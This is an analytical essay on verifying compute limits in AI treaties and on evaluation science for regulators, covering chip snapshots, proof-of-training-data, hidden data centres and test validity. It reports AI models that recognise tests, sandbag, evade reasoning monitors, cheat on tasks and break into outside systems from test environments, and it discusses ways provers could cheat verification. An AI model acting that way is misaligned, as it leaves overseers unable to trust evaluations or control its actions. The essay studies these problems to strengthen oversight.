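Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Leaving the larger model's training out of the smaller model's compute count is harmless under a treaty if the larger model also had to comply with the limit, but it leaves a gap if the larger model predates the treaty or belongs to someone outside it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them so closely. Distillation accounts for only part of this difference. Followers also adopt proven techniques, buy the same training material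 and sometimes steal secrets. A count of a follower's own FLOP would include none of this help.

A developer that continues training its own model must keep a running total of the compute used. Other companies that modify the model take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of its original training compute. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this as about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model exactly at the EU's threshold. If three companies modified a model one after another, each adding 30% to the total compute used so far, they would more than double the original compute (1.3³ ≈ 2.2), and arguably none of them would have exceeded the one-third threshold. The rule spares thousands of small firms from paperwork, which is sensible for a domestic law. If a treaty used the same rule, a state could exploit it by passing a model between companies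 under its control.

A training run split between ten sites with 1,000 chips each would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 289 days as a run at one site with 10,000 chips, if the slower connections between sites did not delay it. But an inspector who saw only one of the ten sites would find a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so verifiers have to add up computation across sites and across companies.

### Proving a training history

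Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early and unusually complete way to do this, named after a language model from 2022. It combines records on the chips with random inspections:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, firmware briefly freezes a chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The prover keeps the copy.
2. The chip computes a hash of the copy and stores it where only the firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
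3. The prover keeps a *training transcript* of each run, consisting of the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes.
5. For each hash, the prover has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The verifier tests whether the transcript is genuine and works out how much compute the run used.

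The weights must be recorded at random moments because a prover who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just beforehand. The method relies on each set of weights being almost unique to the training history that produced it. Shavit considers it plausible, but has not proved, that a cheating prover could not invent a second believable history ending in exactly the same weights.

The inspections can be few because a large run leaves traces on so many chips. Suppose a prover owns C chips and a forbidden run takes up D chip-days, where one chip-day is one chip working for a day. The run then fills a share D/(365 × C) of the year's chip-days. With a snapshot every ten days on average and inspections every 30 days, a chip that took part has a 95% chance of holding an incriminating snapshot. To catch the run with probability p, the verifier needs roughly

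inspections per year ≈ 365 × C × ln(1/(1 − p)) ÷ (0.95 × D)

This approximates Shavit's formula and closely reproduces the paper's figures. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 1.16 million chip-days on chips operating at their full speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If the prover owns 100,000 of these chips, about 76 inspections a year give a 90% chance of catching the run. Assuming full speed is cautious because at 40% utilisation the run would occupy more chip-days and be easier to find.

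Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor chips worldwide. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, finding a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

These numbers hold only for runs of at least twice the limit, because the first 10²⁶ FLOP of a run do not incriminate the prover, who could have stopped there. A verifier can compensate by halving the threshold it checks for. The firmware also has to find the weights in a chip's memory, but developers store them in different places. Some AI chips do other work, such as climate modelling, and in 2023 Shavit saw no simple way to tell which chips should be keeping snapshots. The scheme is also subject to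 the weaknesses of chip security, although it requires only that tampering leave marks an inspector can see.

The hardest step is testing the transcript. Rerunning all of it would take as much computation as the original training, and small rounding differences build up over a long run. In *proof-of-learning*, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021, a verifier reruns only selected stretches between saved versions of the model, but other researchers soon found ways to fool it.

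Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) responded with *proof-of-training-data* in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The prover first commits to the random seed for the run, so it cannot search for a seed that would make a false history pass. A model temporarily does unusually well on examples it has just learned from, so the verifier can compare saved versions of the model to test whether a given piece of data was used at the point recorded in the transcript. In experiments, the method caught a wide range of cheats, including every known attack on proof-of-learning. It could help enforce a compute limit because a prover who understates a run must usually leave out some of its data. However, the evidence is statistical, and the test models were tiny by current standards.

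Later work has reduced the rounding problem. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models at higher precision than needed, rounded the intermediate results, and had the trainer record which way borderline values were rounded. An auditor with a different type of Nvidia chip could then reproduce the training exactly. The larger of their two models had only 117 million parameters, so a run on thousands of chips would be much larger than anything they tested. Cankaya's exact reruns cover larger models, but only for inference.

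Reinforcement learning adds a complication that none of these experiments addressed. When a model learns by using websites and other software, the course of its training depends on how that software responds. A verifier can replay the run only if the prover recorded every response, and it then has to trust the recording.

### Finding undeclared data centres

Snapshots and transcripts are useless for chips that the verifier does not know about. Shavit proposes tracking every chip from the factory, which is feasible because so few companies make them. At each inspection, the verifier checks the serial number to confirm that the owner still has the chip.

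The accounts would need to be very accurate. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A 0.5% error in a registry of that size would be 10,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in the 289 days of the worked example. Chips also break, and a prover could report working chips as broken unless inspectors collect the remains. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in circulation when Shavit wrote, and governments had no way to locate many of them. A verifier cannot rule out training runs small enough to be done on untracked chips.

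Electricity use can also help reveal a hidden data center. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, or roughly twice that with its share of the server and cooling, so 10,000 of them need about 14 megawatts. Grid operators would notice a new customer of that size, but they would have less reason to notice an existing factory that replaced a production line with servers. A state could also generate its own power on site, but it would have to hide the fuel deliveries or a gas pipeline.

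Satellite images can reveal construction, cooling equipment and substations, and infrared sensors can pick up waste heat. These methods work well for the giant campuses where companies train their largest models, but poorly for a 14-megawatt data center inside an old industrial plant. An image would usually justify suspicion rather than an accusation, so an agreement would need to include a right to inspect suspicious sites at short notice.

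If sales records, power data and images each missed a hidden site half the time, all three would miss it more often than the one time in eight expected if their failures were independent. Servers inside an aluminium smelter, for example, would evade both the power data and the images, so detection would depend mostly on sales records. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies can also help, since hundreds of people may know about a data centre of this size.

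### How efficiency gains weaken a fixed limit

The strongest objection to limits on training compute is that developers keep learning to train more capable models with less of it. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ FLOP. They include models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the first phase of training. California's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold therefore misses some models at or near the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that relying on 10²⁶ had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news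 report.

Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, are exceptions that exceeded 10²⁶. If so, the threshold still covers the strongest models for now.

Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, it falls 36-fold in two years. The table applies this rate to a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, assuming the chips from the worked example and Shavit's inspections.

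| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP needed for the same capability | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Time on 10,000 chips | 289 days | 48 days | 8 days |
| Chips needed to finish in 289 days | 10,000 | 1,700 | 280 |
| Yearly inspections for an owner of 100,000 chips | 76 | 460 | 2,750 |

After two years, training the model would take less compute than even the EU's threshold. A developer who stayed just under a fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP could then train a model that would take 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP today. The hidden data centre would need only about 0.4 megawatts instead of 14, too little to identify it from satellite images or grid records.

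The sixfold rate may not hold for every run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. At that rate, training the equivalent of today's 10²⁶ FLOP model would still take 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years from now.

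Part of the difference may be scale. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little for small runs and much more for large ones. That would be mildly good news for verifiers, because a cheat with a few hundred chips would gain less than a company with a hundred thousand. But Patel and Han could only test public methods, and companies keep their best ones secret. There are also signs that progress is accelerating. Radar Digital reports that METR estimates OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in the previous four years. The models' measured capabilities have not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

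backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on compute verification. One such proposal, known as Plan A, would let developers publish their algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them. If smaller clusters suffice, a secret project becomes easier and the pause has to be shorter.

### Lowering the limit, or limiting something else

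The simplest reply is to lower the threshold. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026, although it expects the change to cover more of its own models than of most competitors', according to McCandlish. At sixfold gains a year, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress, and regulators would have to cut the threshold sixfold every year to keep covering models of the same capability. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission adjust its threshold for better algorithms without new legislation, but a treaty would need a schedule agreed in advance to avoid renegotiating each cut. Each cut also covers more developers who pose little risk, and the table shows how quickly the number of inspections grows.

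Regulators could instead limit what models can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed shared limits based partly on pretraining loss. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought this much better than using compute alone, because loss also reflects gains in efficiency. Kaplan objects that reinforcement learning can improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better (lower) loss than its o3, at 0.876 against 0.902, but scored lower on Anthropic's index of capabilities, at 137 against 149, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. It could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat.

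Kaplan would rather combine tests of finished models with external auditors working inside companies and a delay before developers use a new model to build the next. Tests avoid the problem of efficiency, but an inspector can test a model only once it exists and only if the prover hands it over. A state with a secret model would not submit it, so a limit on capabilities still depends on finding hidden training.

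A third possibility is to check what kind of work the chips are doing instead of how much. If an agreement banned all large-scale training outside a few monitored sites, the verifier would only have to establish that chips elsewhere were not being used for training, without counting FLOP. More efficient algorithms would not make that training lawful, but they would make ever smaller clusters worth checking. Reinforcement learning is again hard to identify, because so much of it looks like inference.

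Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company divides its compute between uses, and Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators on its premises verify such figures. It is uncertain how much the public would learn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic also announced that it had postponed the start of a training run from November to January, and techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider can confirm the delay. Chip snapshots or power records could settle such questions without revealing anything about the model.

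### Which research keeps its value

Efficiency gains affect some research projects much more than others. A chip feature that only counts FLOP towards a fixed limit looks like a poor investment. On Ansari's estimates, chip mechanisms begun in 2026 would be in wide use no earlier than late 2031. If efficiency improved sixfold a year for five years, the compute needed to train today's 10²⁶ FLOP model would fall almost 8,000-fold, and 10,000 chips could finish the run in under an hour. The trend may well slow before then, but even the twofold yearly rate would cut the compute about 30-fold.

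Methods for testing transcripts and for distinguishing training from inference are useful wherever the limit is set, and would also be useful under a ban on certain kinds of work. The most informative next experiment would replay part of a real training run on a thousand or more chips, including some reinforcement learning. This would require cooperation from a company with a cluster that large, so a grant alone may not be enough.

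Two other gaps are cheap to fill. Regulators need clear rules for counting reinforcement learning and repeated modifications, which a handful of specialists could draft without any hardware. They also need to know how efficiency gains vary with scale to decide when to move a threshold. Patel and Han's largest runs would each take about seven hours on one chip in the worked example. A run a thousand times larger would take a hundred such chips about three days, which a modest grant could cover.

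Detecting hidden data centres deserves more attention than chip designers give it. It is probably the weakest of the four checks, and it gets harder as the cluster needed to cheat gets smaller. Better satellite analysis would help mainly with large sites. A reliable chip registry would also cover small ones, and it is easier to start one now, before most of the chips that will matter in 2030 have shipped.

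## Evaluation science that regulators can use

Regulators can avoid the problem of efficiency gains by limiting what a model can do, but they then have to trust the evaluations that measure those capabilities. Evidence that one model solves more hacking tasks than another is useful to researchers even if the tasks are artificial and the numbers rough, but a regulator who blocks a product because of it may have to defend the decision in court.

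OpenAI draws a similar line in its own testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for two models released in November, has separate sections for evaluations that help decide whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability and for "additional informational assessments". An evaluation that decides something needs four properties:

- *Validity* means that the test measures the ability it names. A quiz on biology is a poor test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen if the hard part is laboratory skill.
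- *Reliability* means that the test gives the same result when the same testers, or different ones, repeat it.
- The testers know roughly how far the score underestimates the model. *Elicitation* is the effort they spend to bring out its best performance, for example through better instructions, more tools or more attempts. Some user will eventually try harder than they did.
- A rule fixed in advance connects each score to an action.

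### Statistical error near a legal line

Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that can complete at least 45% of a certain class of cyberattacks, and a model succeeds at 40 of 100 independent tasks. The uncertainty in that result is

standard error = √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 30% to 50%, so the model's true success rate could be above or below the threshold.

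The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof. A company that must show its model is below 45% cannot do so, and neither can a regulator that must show the model is above 45%. Legislators can assign this burden without any research. Testers can also narrow the interval, but halving its width takes four times as many tasks. With 160 successes in 400 tasks, the interval would run from 35.2% to 44.8%, with its upper end just below the 45% threshold.

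These figures assume that the tasks are independent. If the 100 tasks are really 20 groups of five near-copies, and the model solves all or none of each group, the test gives only 20 independent results and the interval widens to about 19% to 61%. Running each task ten times does not help much, because it shows how consistently the model handles those tasks, not how it would do on others.

It is already hard to tell whether Anthropic has crossed one of the thresholds in its safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says the threshold applies once AI has made overall progress in capabilities twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz reports in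 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's estimate is compatible with either view, so a regulator would need a rule for what to do when the interval includes the threshold.

### Whether a test measures what it names

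Many published benchmarks would not meet a legal standard of proof. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half aimed to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear and agreed definition. Only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models.

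METR's *time horizon* is the best-known attempt to give scores a meaning outside the test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's success rate to human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

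The choice of a 50% success rate greatly affects the measured time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A law covering models with time horizons above one hour would therefore apply to this model at 50% but not at 80%. Both definitions are valid for different purposes. A 50% success rate is enough for a hacker who can retry freely, while a user who needs an agent to run unsupervised would care more about 80% or 99%.

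The original estimate for Opus 4.5 was also imprecise, with an upper bound 4.4 times the estimate. METR (2026) reduced that ratio to 2.3 by expanding its set of tasks. But METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He objects that METR based its estimates of how long people take on a small, biased sample, and that the tasks are unrealistic. Software can score all the tasks automatically, which rules out most work that calls for judgement. Mistakes rarely carry a penalty, and no task involves working with or against other agents. METR itself listed these differences from real work.

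One way to test the objection is to compare the benchmark with real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, estimated success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The 50% time horizon on this work would therefore be near the two-to-four-hour range, while METR's November figures for the best public models run up to 27 hours. Differences in the models, tasks and estimates of human time explain an unknown part of this gap. On this evidence, Witkin is right that the benchmark overstates what models can do in practice, but wrong that it reveals almost nothing, because success on real tasks has also been rising.

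The average also masks large differences between kinds of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and at 25% of those that involved writing the software that serves models to users. A regulator worried about a particular ability would need a test of that ability.

Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*: no existing scale for AI capability has equal steps. One extra degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but a rise from 40% to 50% on a benchmark may be a larger or smaller gain in ability than a rise from 80% to 90%. Lewis argues that scores can usually rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. This is a serious problem for a rule that limits how fast capabilities may grow, but less so for a rule with a single threshold, which only has to place a model above or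 below a line tied to a real danger.

### How far a score underestimates a model

Even a valid test underestimates a model's capabilities if the testers do not draw out its best performance. One way this happens is by limiting how many tokens the model can use, an effect the UK AI Security Institute measured in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). It had seven models attack simulated networks, one of which took 32 steps to break into completely, under different token limits. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker could get the same improvement by paying for more tokens, without any special skill.

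A regulator who saw only the results for 10 million tokens would underestimate what a well-funded criminal could do with the same model. The absence of a plateau is a more awkward problem, because a score that is still rising when the money runs out is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers have some reason to think they are near the model's limit once more effort stops raising the score. An evaluation report for a regulator should therefore show scores at several levels of effort, ideally from more than one team, since a team may have a blind spot that a larger budget would not fix.

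The bound also goes out of date. Users keep finding better instructions and tools after a model's release, so a model that was well below a legal threshold in January could exceed it in June with the same weights. A rule could require periodic retesting or set the threshold low enough to leave a margin. Setting the margin requires data on how much scores usually rise after release, which evaluators could collect by retesting old models with new methods.

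### Models that recognise tests

A model may also perform differently because it recognises the test, a problem known as *evaluation awareness*. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to say which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. A model would need this ability to adjust its behaviour to a test, but telling tests from real use when asked does not prove that it behaves differently in them.

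The problem has grown since. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to system card passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

A simple model shows how awareness could mislead a regulator. Let a be the share of tests that the model recognises, and suppose that it always behaves well in those. In the other tests it misbehaves at the same rate as in real use. Then

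measured rate of misbehaviour = (1 − a) × real rate

If a model behaves unsafely 10% of the time in real use, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests, testers measure a rate of 2%. If its successor recognises 95%, they measure 0.5%. The new model looks four times safer, although its behaviour in real use has not changed. The result is reliable but not valid, so repeating the test would not reveal the error.

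A related risk in tests of ability is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. METR looked for this when it evaluated GPT-5 before release. An AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning and found sandbagging unlikely, though it also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about whether anything could have made the results misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that the answers increased METR's confidence and that the approach would need considerable work as models improved. The checklist relies on the developer to answer accurately. The review works only if a model's written reasoning is honest and readable, which GPT-6.2 Astra's skill at evading monitors puts in doubt.

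Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems from test environments connected to the internet, as Infosecurity Magazine notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic later judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. More realistic tests are harder for a model to spot, but a model that has seen many of them may also be more likely to mistake a real situation for a test.

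### Capabilities that outgrow the tests

A test stops being informative once models pass nearly all of it. METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026), and by early 2026 the best models were solving some of the hardest. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR had few tasks left that the model could not do, so it had little evidence of where the model's limit was.

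METR built longer tasks in response. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow about tenfold in a year, so a test suited to a 27-hour horizon today would need 270-hour tasks by the end of 2027. Each task would take a skilled person nearly seven working weeks, during which the models' horizon would grow by about a third. If METR paid three people $100 an hour to attempt each of 100 such tasks, the human comparison alone would cost about $8 million.

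Money may not be enough to keep this method going. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tests on its coding and optimisation tasks, and human time is a poor measure of tasks that few people can do at all. Models still lag behind people on tasks that need judgement, but scoring these is slow and experts disagree. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So AI is not yet easing the shortage of people who can design evaluations, at least at METR.

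### Testing a model without seeing it

Developers guard their models, and evaluators have reasons to guard their tests. A developer that sees the questions can train on them, and a test of knowledge about nuclear weapons may itself be classified. At the AViD workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, presented ways to run an audit in which neither side reveals its secrets to the other, as *AViD Workshop 2026* reports. One way to do it with confidential computing would be as follows:

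1. The developer encrypts the model's weights, and the evaluator encrypts the questions and the scoring program.
2. Both sides inspect the software that will run the test and agree on what it may release, such as a single score.
3. The software starts in a chip's protected area, and the chip sends both sides an attestation that it is running the agreed version.
4. Each side checks the attestation and only then sends its decryption key to the protected area.
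5. The software runs the test and releases a signed statement that contains the score, a hash of the weights and a hash of the questions.
6. The protected area erases everything else.

In step 2, the parties would need to cap both the length of the result and the number of runs. A scoring program with unrestricted output could be used to extract the model's weights, and a developer allowed unlimited runs could learn about the questions from small changes in its score.

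The method also inherits the weaknesses of confidential computing. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current versions are usually impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

Secrecy also makes evaluation results harder to interpret. METR caught GPT-5 cheating because the model's reasoning was read, and an evaluator who receives only a score cannot tell whether the model solved the tasks, guessed the expected answers or recognised the test. A second AI model in the protected area could read the transcripts and release only totals, for example that 12 of 400 answers looked like cheating. Participants at AViD raised this kind of confidential analysis as a question for research. Both sides would have to trust the reviewing model, which would itself need to be evaluated.

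### Proving that the tested model is the deployed one

A good evaluation result is of little use if the developer then releases a different model. A chip that serves customers can attest to the hash of the weights it has loaded, and anyone can easily compare this with the hash of the tested model in the signed statement from a confidential evaluation. Without trusted chips, a verifier could check by rerunning a sample of answers on the tested weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proof of which version is running as technically tractable and commercially useful.

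Identifying a model by a hash of its weights may be stricter than regulators want. If a developer compresses the weights to save memory, or trains the model for another hour to fix a bug, the hash changes even though the model's behaviour may hardly change. Requiring a full evaluation each time would be expensive and would discourage developers from fixing bugs. Exempting small changes would require a test for what counts as small, and nobody can determine that from the weights. A short retest on a random selection of the original tasks is a plausible compromise.

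A model's behaviour also depends on the instructions, tools, safety filters and limits on how long it can run that developers add, so matching weights do not guarantee matching behaviour. The UK institute's results show that the token budget alone can change a score considerably. The signed statement should therefore cover these settings too, and a developer that wanted to give customers ten times the token budget would need a new statement.

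The comparison also covers only the copies that someone checks. Developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them. Until a model is released, customers receive no answers from it that an outsider could verify.

### What rules ask of evaluators

Existing and proposed rules differ in what they require of a test and in what happens after a bad result. Companies can voluntarily use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its requirements are the closest to the four properties above. For models with systemic risk, signatories commit to valid and reproducible evaluations, elicitation good enough to minimise underestimates, and steps against sandbagging. California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among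 US states and other countries on this approach, in which developers write and publish their own safety frameworks.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. None is law. Meanwhile, the White House has obtained a voluntary accord from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results (PYMNTS, *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*).

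| Rule | Who evaluates | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer and, with some exceptions, independent outside evaluators | The developer must reduce the risk to a level that it has defined as acceptable |
| SB 53 (California) | The developer, which must disclose how far outsiders took part | The developer must follow its own published framework |
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator that works with the company | A committee of the company's board sees that it fixes the problem |
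| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | Independent verification organisations | The government could block the model, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Independent verification organisations | The developer could not release the model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary could block release |

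Evaluations need to be more rigorous when their results carry stricter consequences. A vague evaluation under SB 53 results in a vague public document, but under the MONITOR Act it could keep a harmless product off the market or let a dangerous one through. The losing side would then have a strong reason to challenge the statistics.

The draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". If Lewis is right, no current scale can measure such a rate. CAISI could still define growth as points gained on a single index, but companies would then have a reason to improve in ways the index misses. The draft also allows limits on the inputs to AI development, which may be easier to define.

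Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that time, from 27 hours to about five months of full-time work. CAISI would therefore have to write rules now for tests that do not yet exist. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the draft's biggest problem, but without it CAISI would have to enforce safety standards with today's tests.

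On 3 December the signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard notes in *US AI accord*. Six companies could hire six auditors who measure different things, and their results would not be comparable.

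### Who the evaluators answer to

The evaluator METR takes no money from AI companies, but it needs their permission to study unreleased models. When it assessed AI's effect on research at Anthropic, the company could redact anything that was not public. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and state whether its findings depended on them. This safeguard lets readers know that evidence is missing, but it does not let them check the conclusions, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep competitors from learning anything that would speed them up, which is a legitimate reason but one that outsiders cannot verify.

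In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. By December OpenAI was allowing at least some form of this, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*. An embedded evaluator could see how a model behaves in daily use, where there are fewer cues that it is being tested, and could compare versions that are never released. But a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back may soften a finding. Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, had called for a law that would impose "truly independent monitors" on every company (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

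Supporters of private verification think a market would adapt faster than a government agency. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, wants competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. But an AI company that can choose its verifier may prefer the one most likely to approve its model, which would lead verifiers to compete on leniency. Accountability for outcomes would counter this for common harms such as fraud, but a verifier that wrongly approved a catastrophically dangerous model might collect fees for years before anyone found out.

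An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act addressed part of the problem by having a Commerce Department official license the assessors, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains. Licensing keeps out incompetent assessors, but companies can still choose the most lenient of those who qualify. Letting the regulator assign assessors and pay them from a levy on developers would address more of the problem.

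The government could instead test models itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that, with only about five leading developers, this could be faster and more independent than creating a private testing industry from scratch. But it warns that a testing requirement will be effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Government evaluators also depend on politicians, who may want a national champion's product released on time. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has described a mixture in which private auditors report to company boards and officials keep the power to check and enforce (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). That seems the most practical arrangement while CAISI is small, provided that officials regularly repeat some of the auditors' tests to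 discourage leniency.

### Whether evaluation is still short of investment

METR has raised more money than it can quickly spend, so the argument that evaluation is underinvested in has to be narrower than it was in 2024. The argument is weak for running more of the current kinds of test at the best-known organisations, because they lack people more than funds. New rules could change this quickly, since six companies looking for auditors in the same month will compete for the same few specialists.

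The case is stronger for research on what tests prove. A new benchmark gives its makers a publication and its users a ranking, while a study that finds an old benchmark invalid gives nobody a product. No public figures separate spending on the two, so the claim that the second is neglected rests on indirect evidence, such as the lack of statistics in most of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed. But several useful experiments look feasible with modest sums:

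- Several teams could test the same model separately, with rising budgets, to measure how much scores depend on the tester.
- Researchers could train models to hide a known ability or to misbehave only when they do not suspect a test, then pay evaluators who do not know the answer to look for it. The share they miss would be a direct estimate of the error in their other work.
- Developers could match benchmark scores with records of real tasks like OpenAI's, for many models at once, to find out which tests predict performance in use.

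The last of these depends mostly on access. OpenAI already has the records, and a grant would not give an outside group access to them. Nor would a grant let the group test unreleased models, read their reasoning or learn how a developer trained them. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, sees support for third-party auditing among both large developers and safety advocates. If Congress acted on that support by creating a right of access, it could do more for evaluation science than another large donation, and it would make later donations more useful.

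## Why the work is undersupplied, and what would change that

Evaluators already have customers, such as the six companies that agreed to hire auditors by the end of December. Verification researchers have none, because no government has yet signed an agreement that would require their tools. Advocates of more investment also attribute the shortage of work to expensive hardware, a lack of serious attempts to break the designs, and skills spread across several professions.

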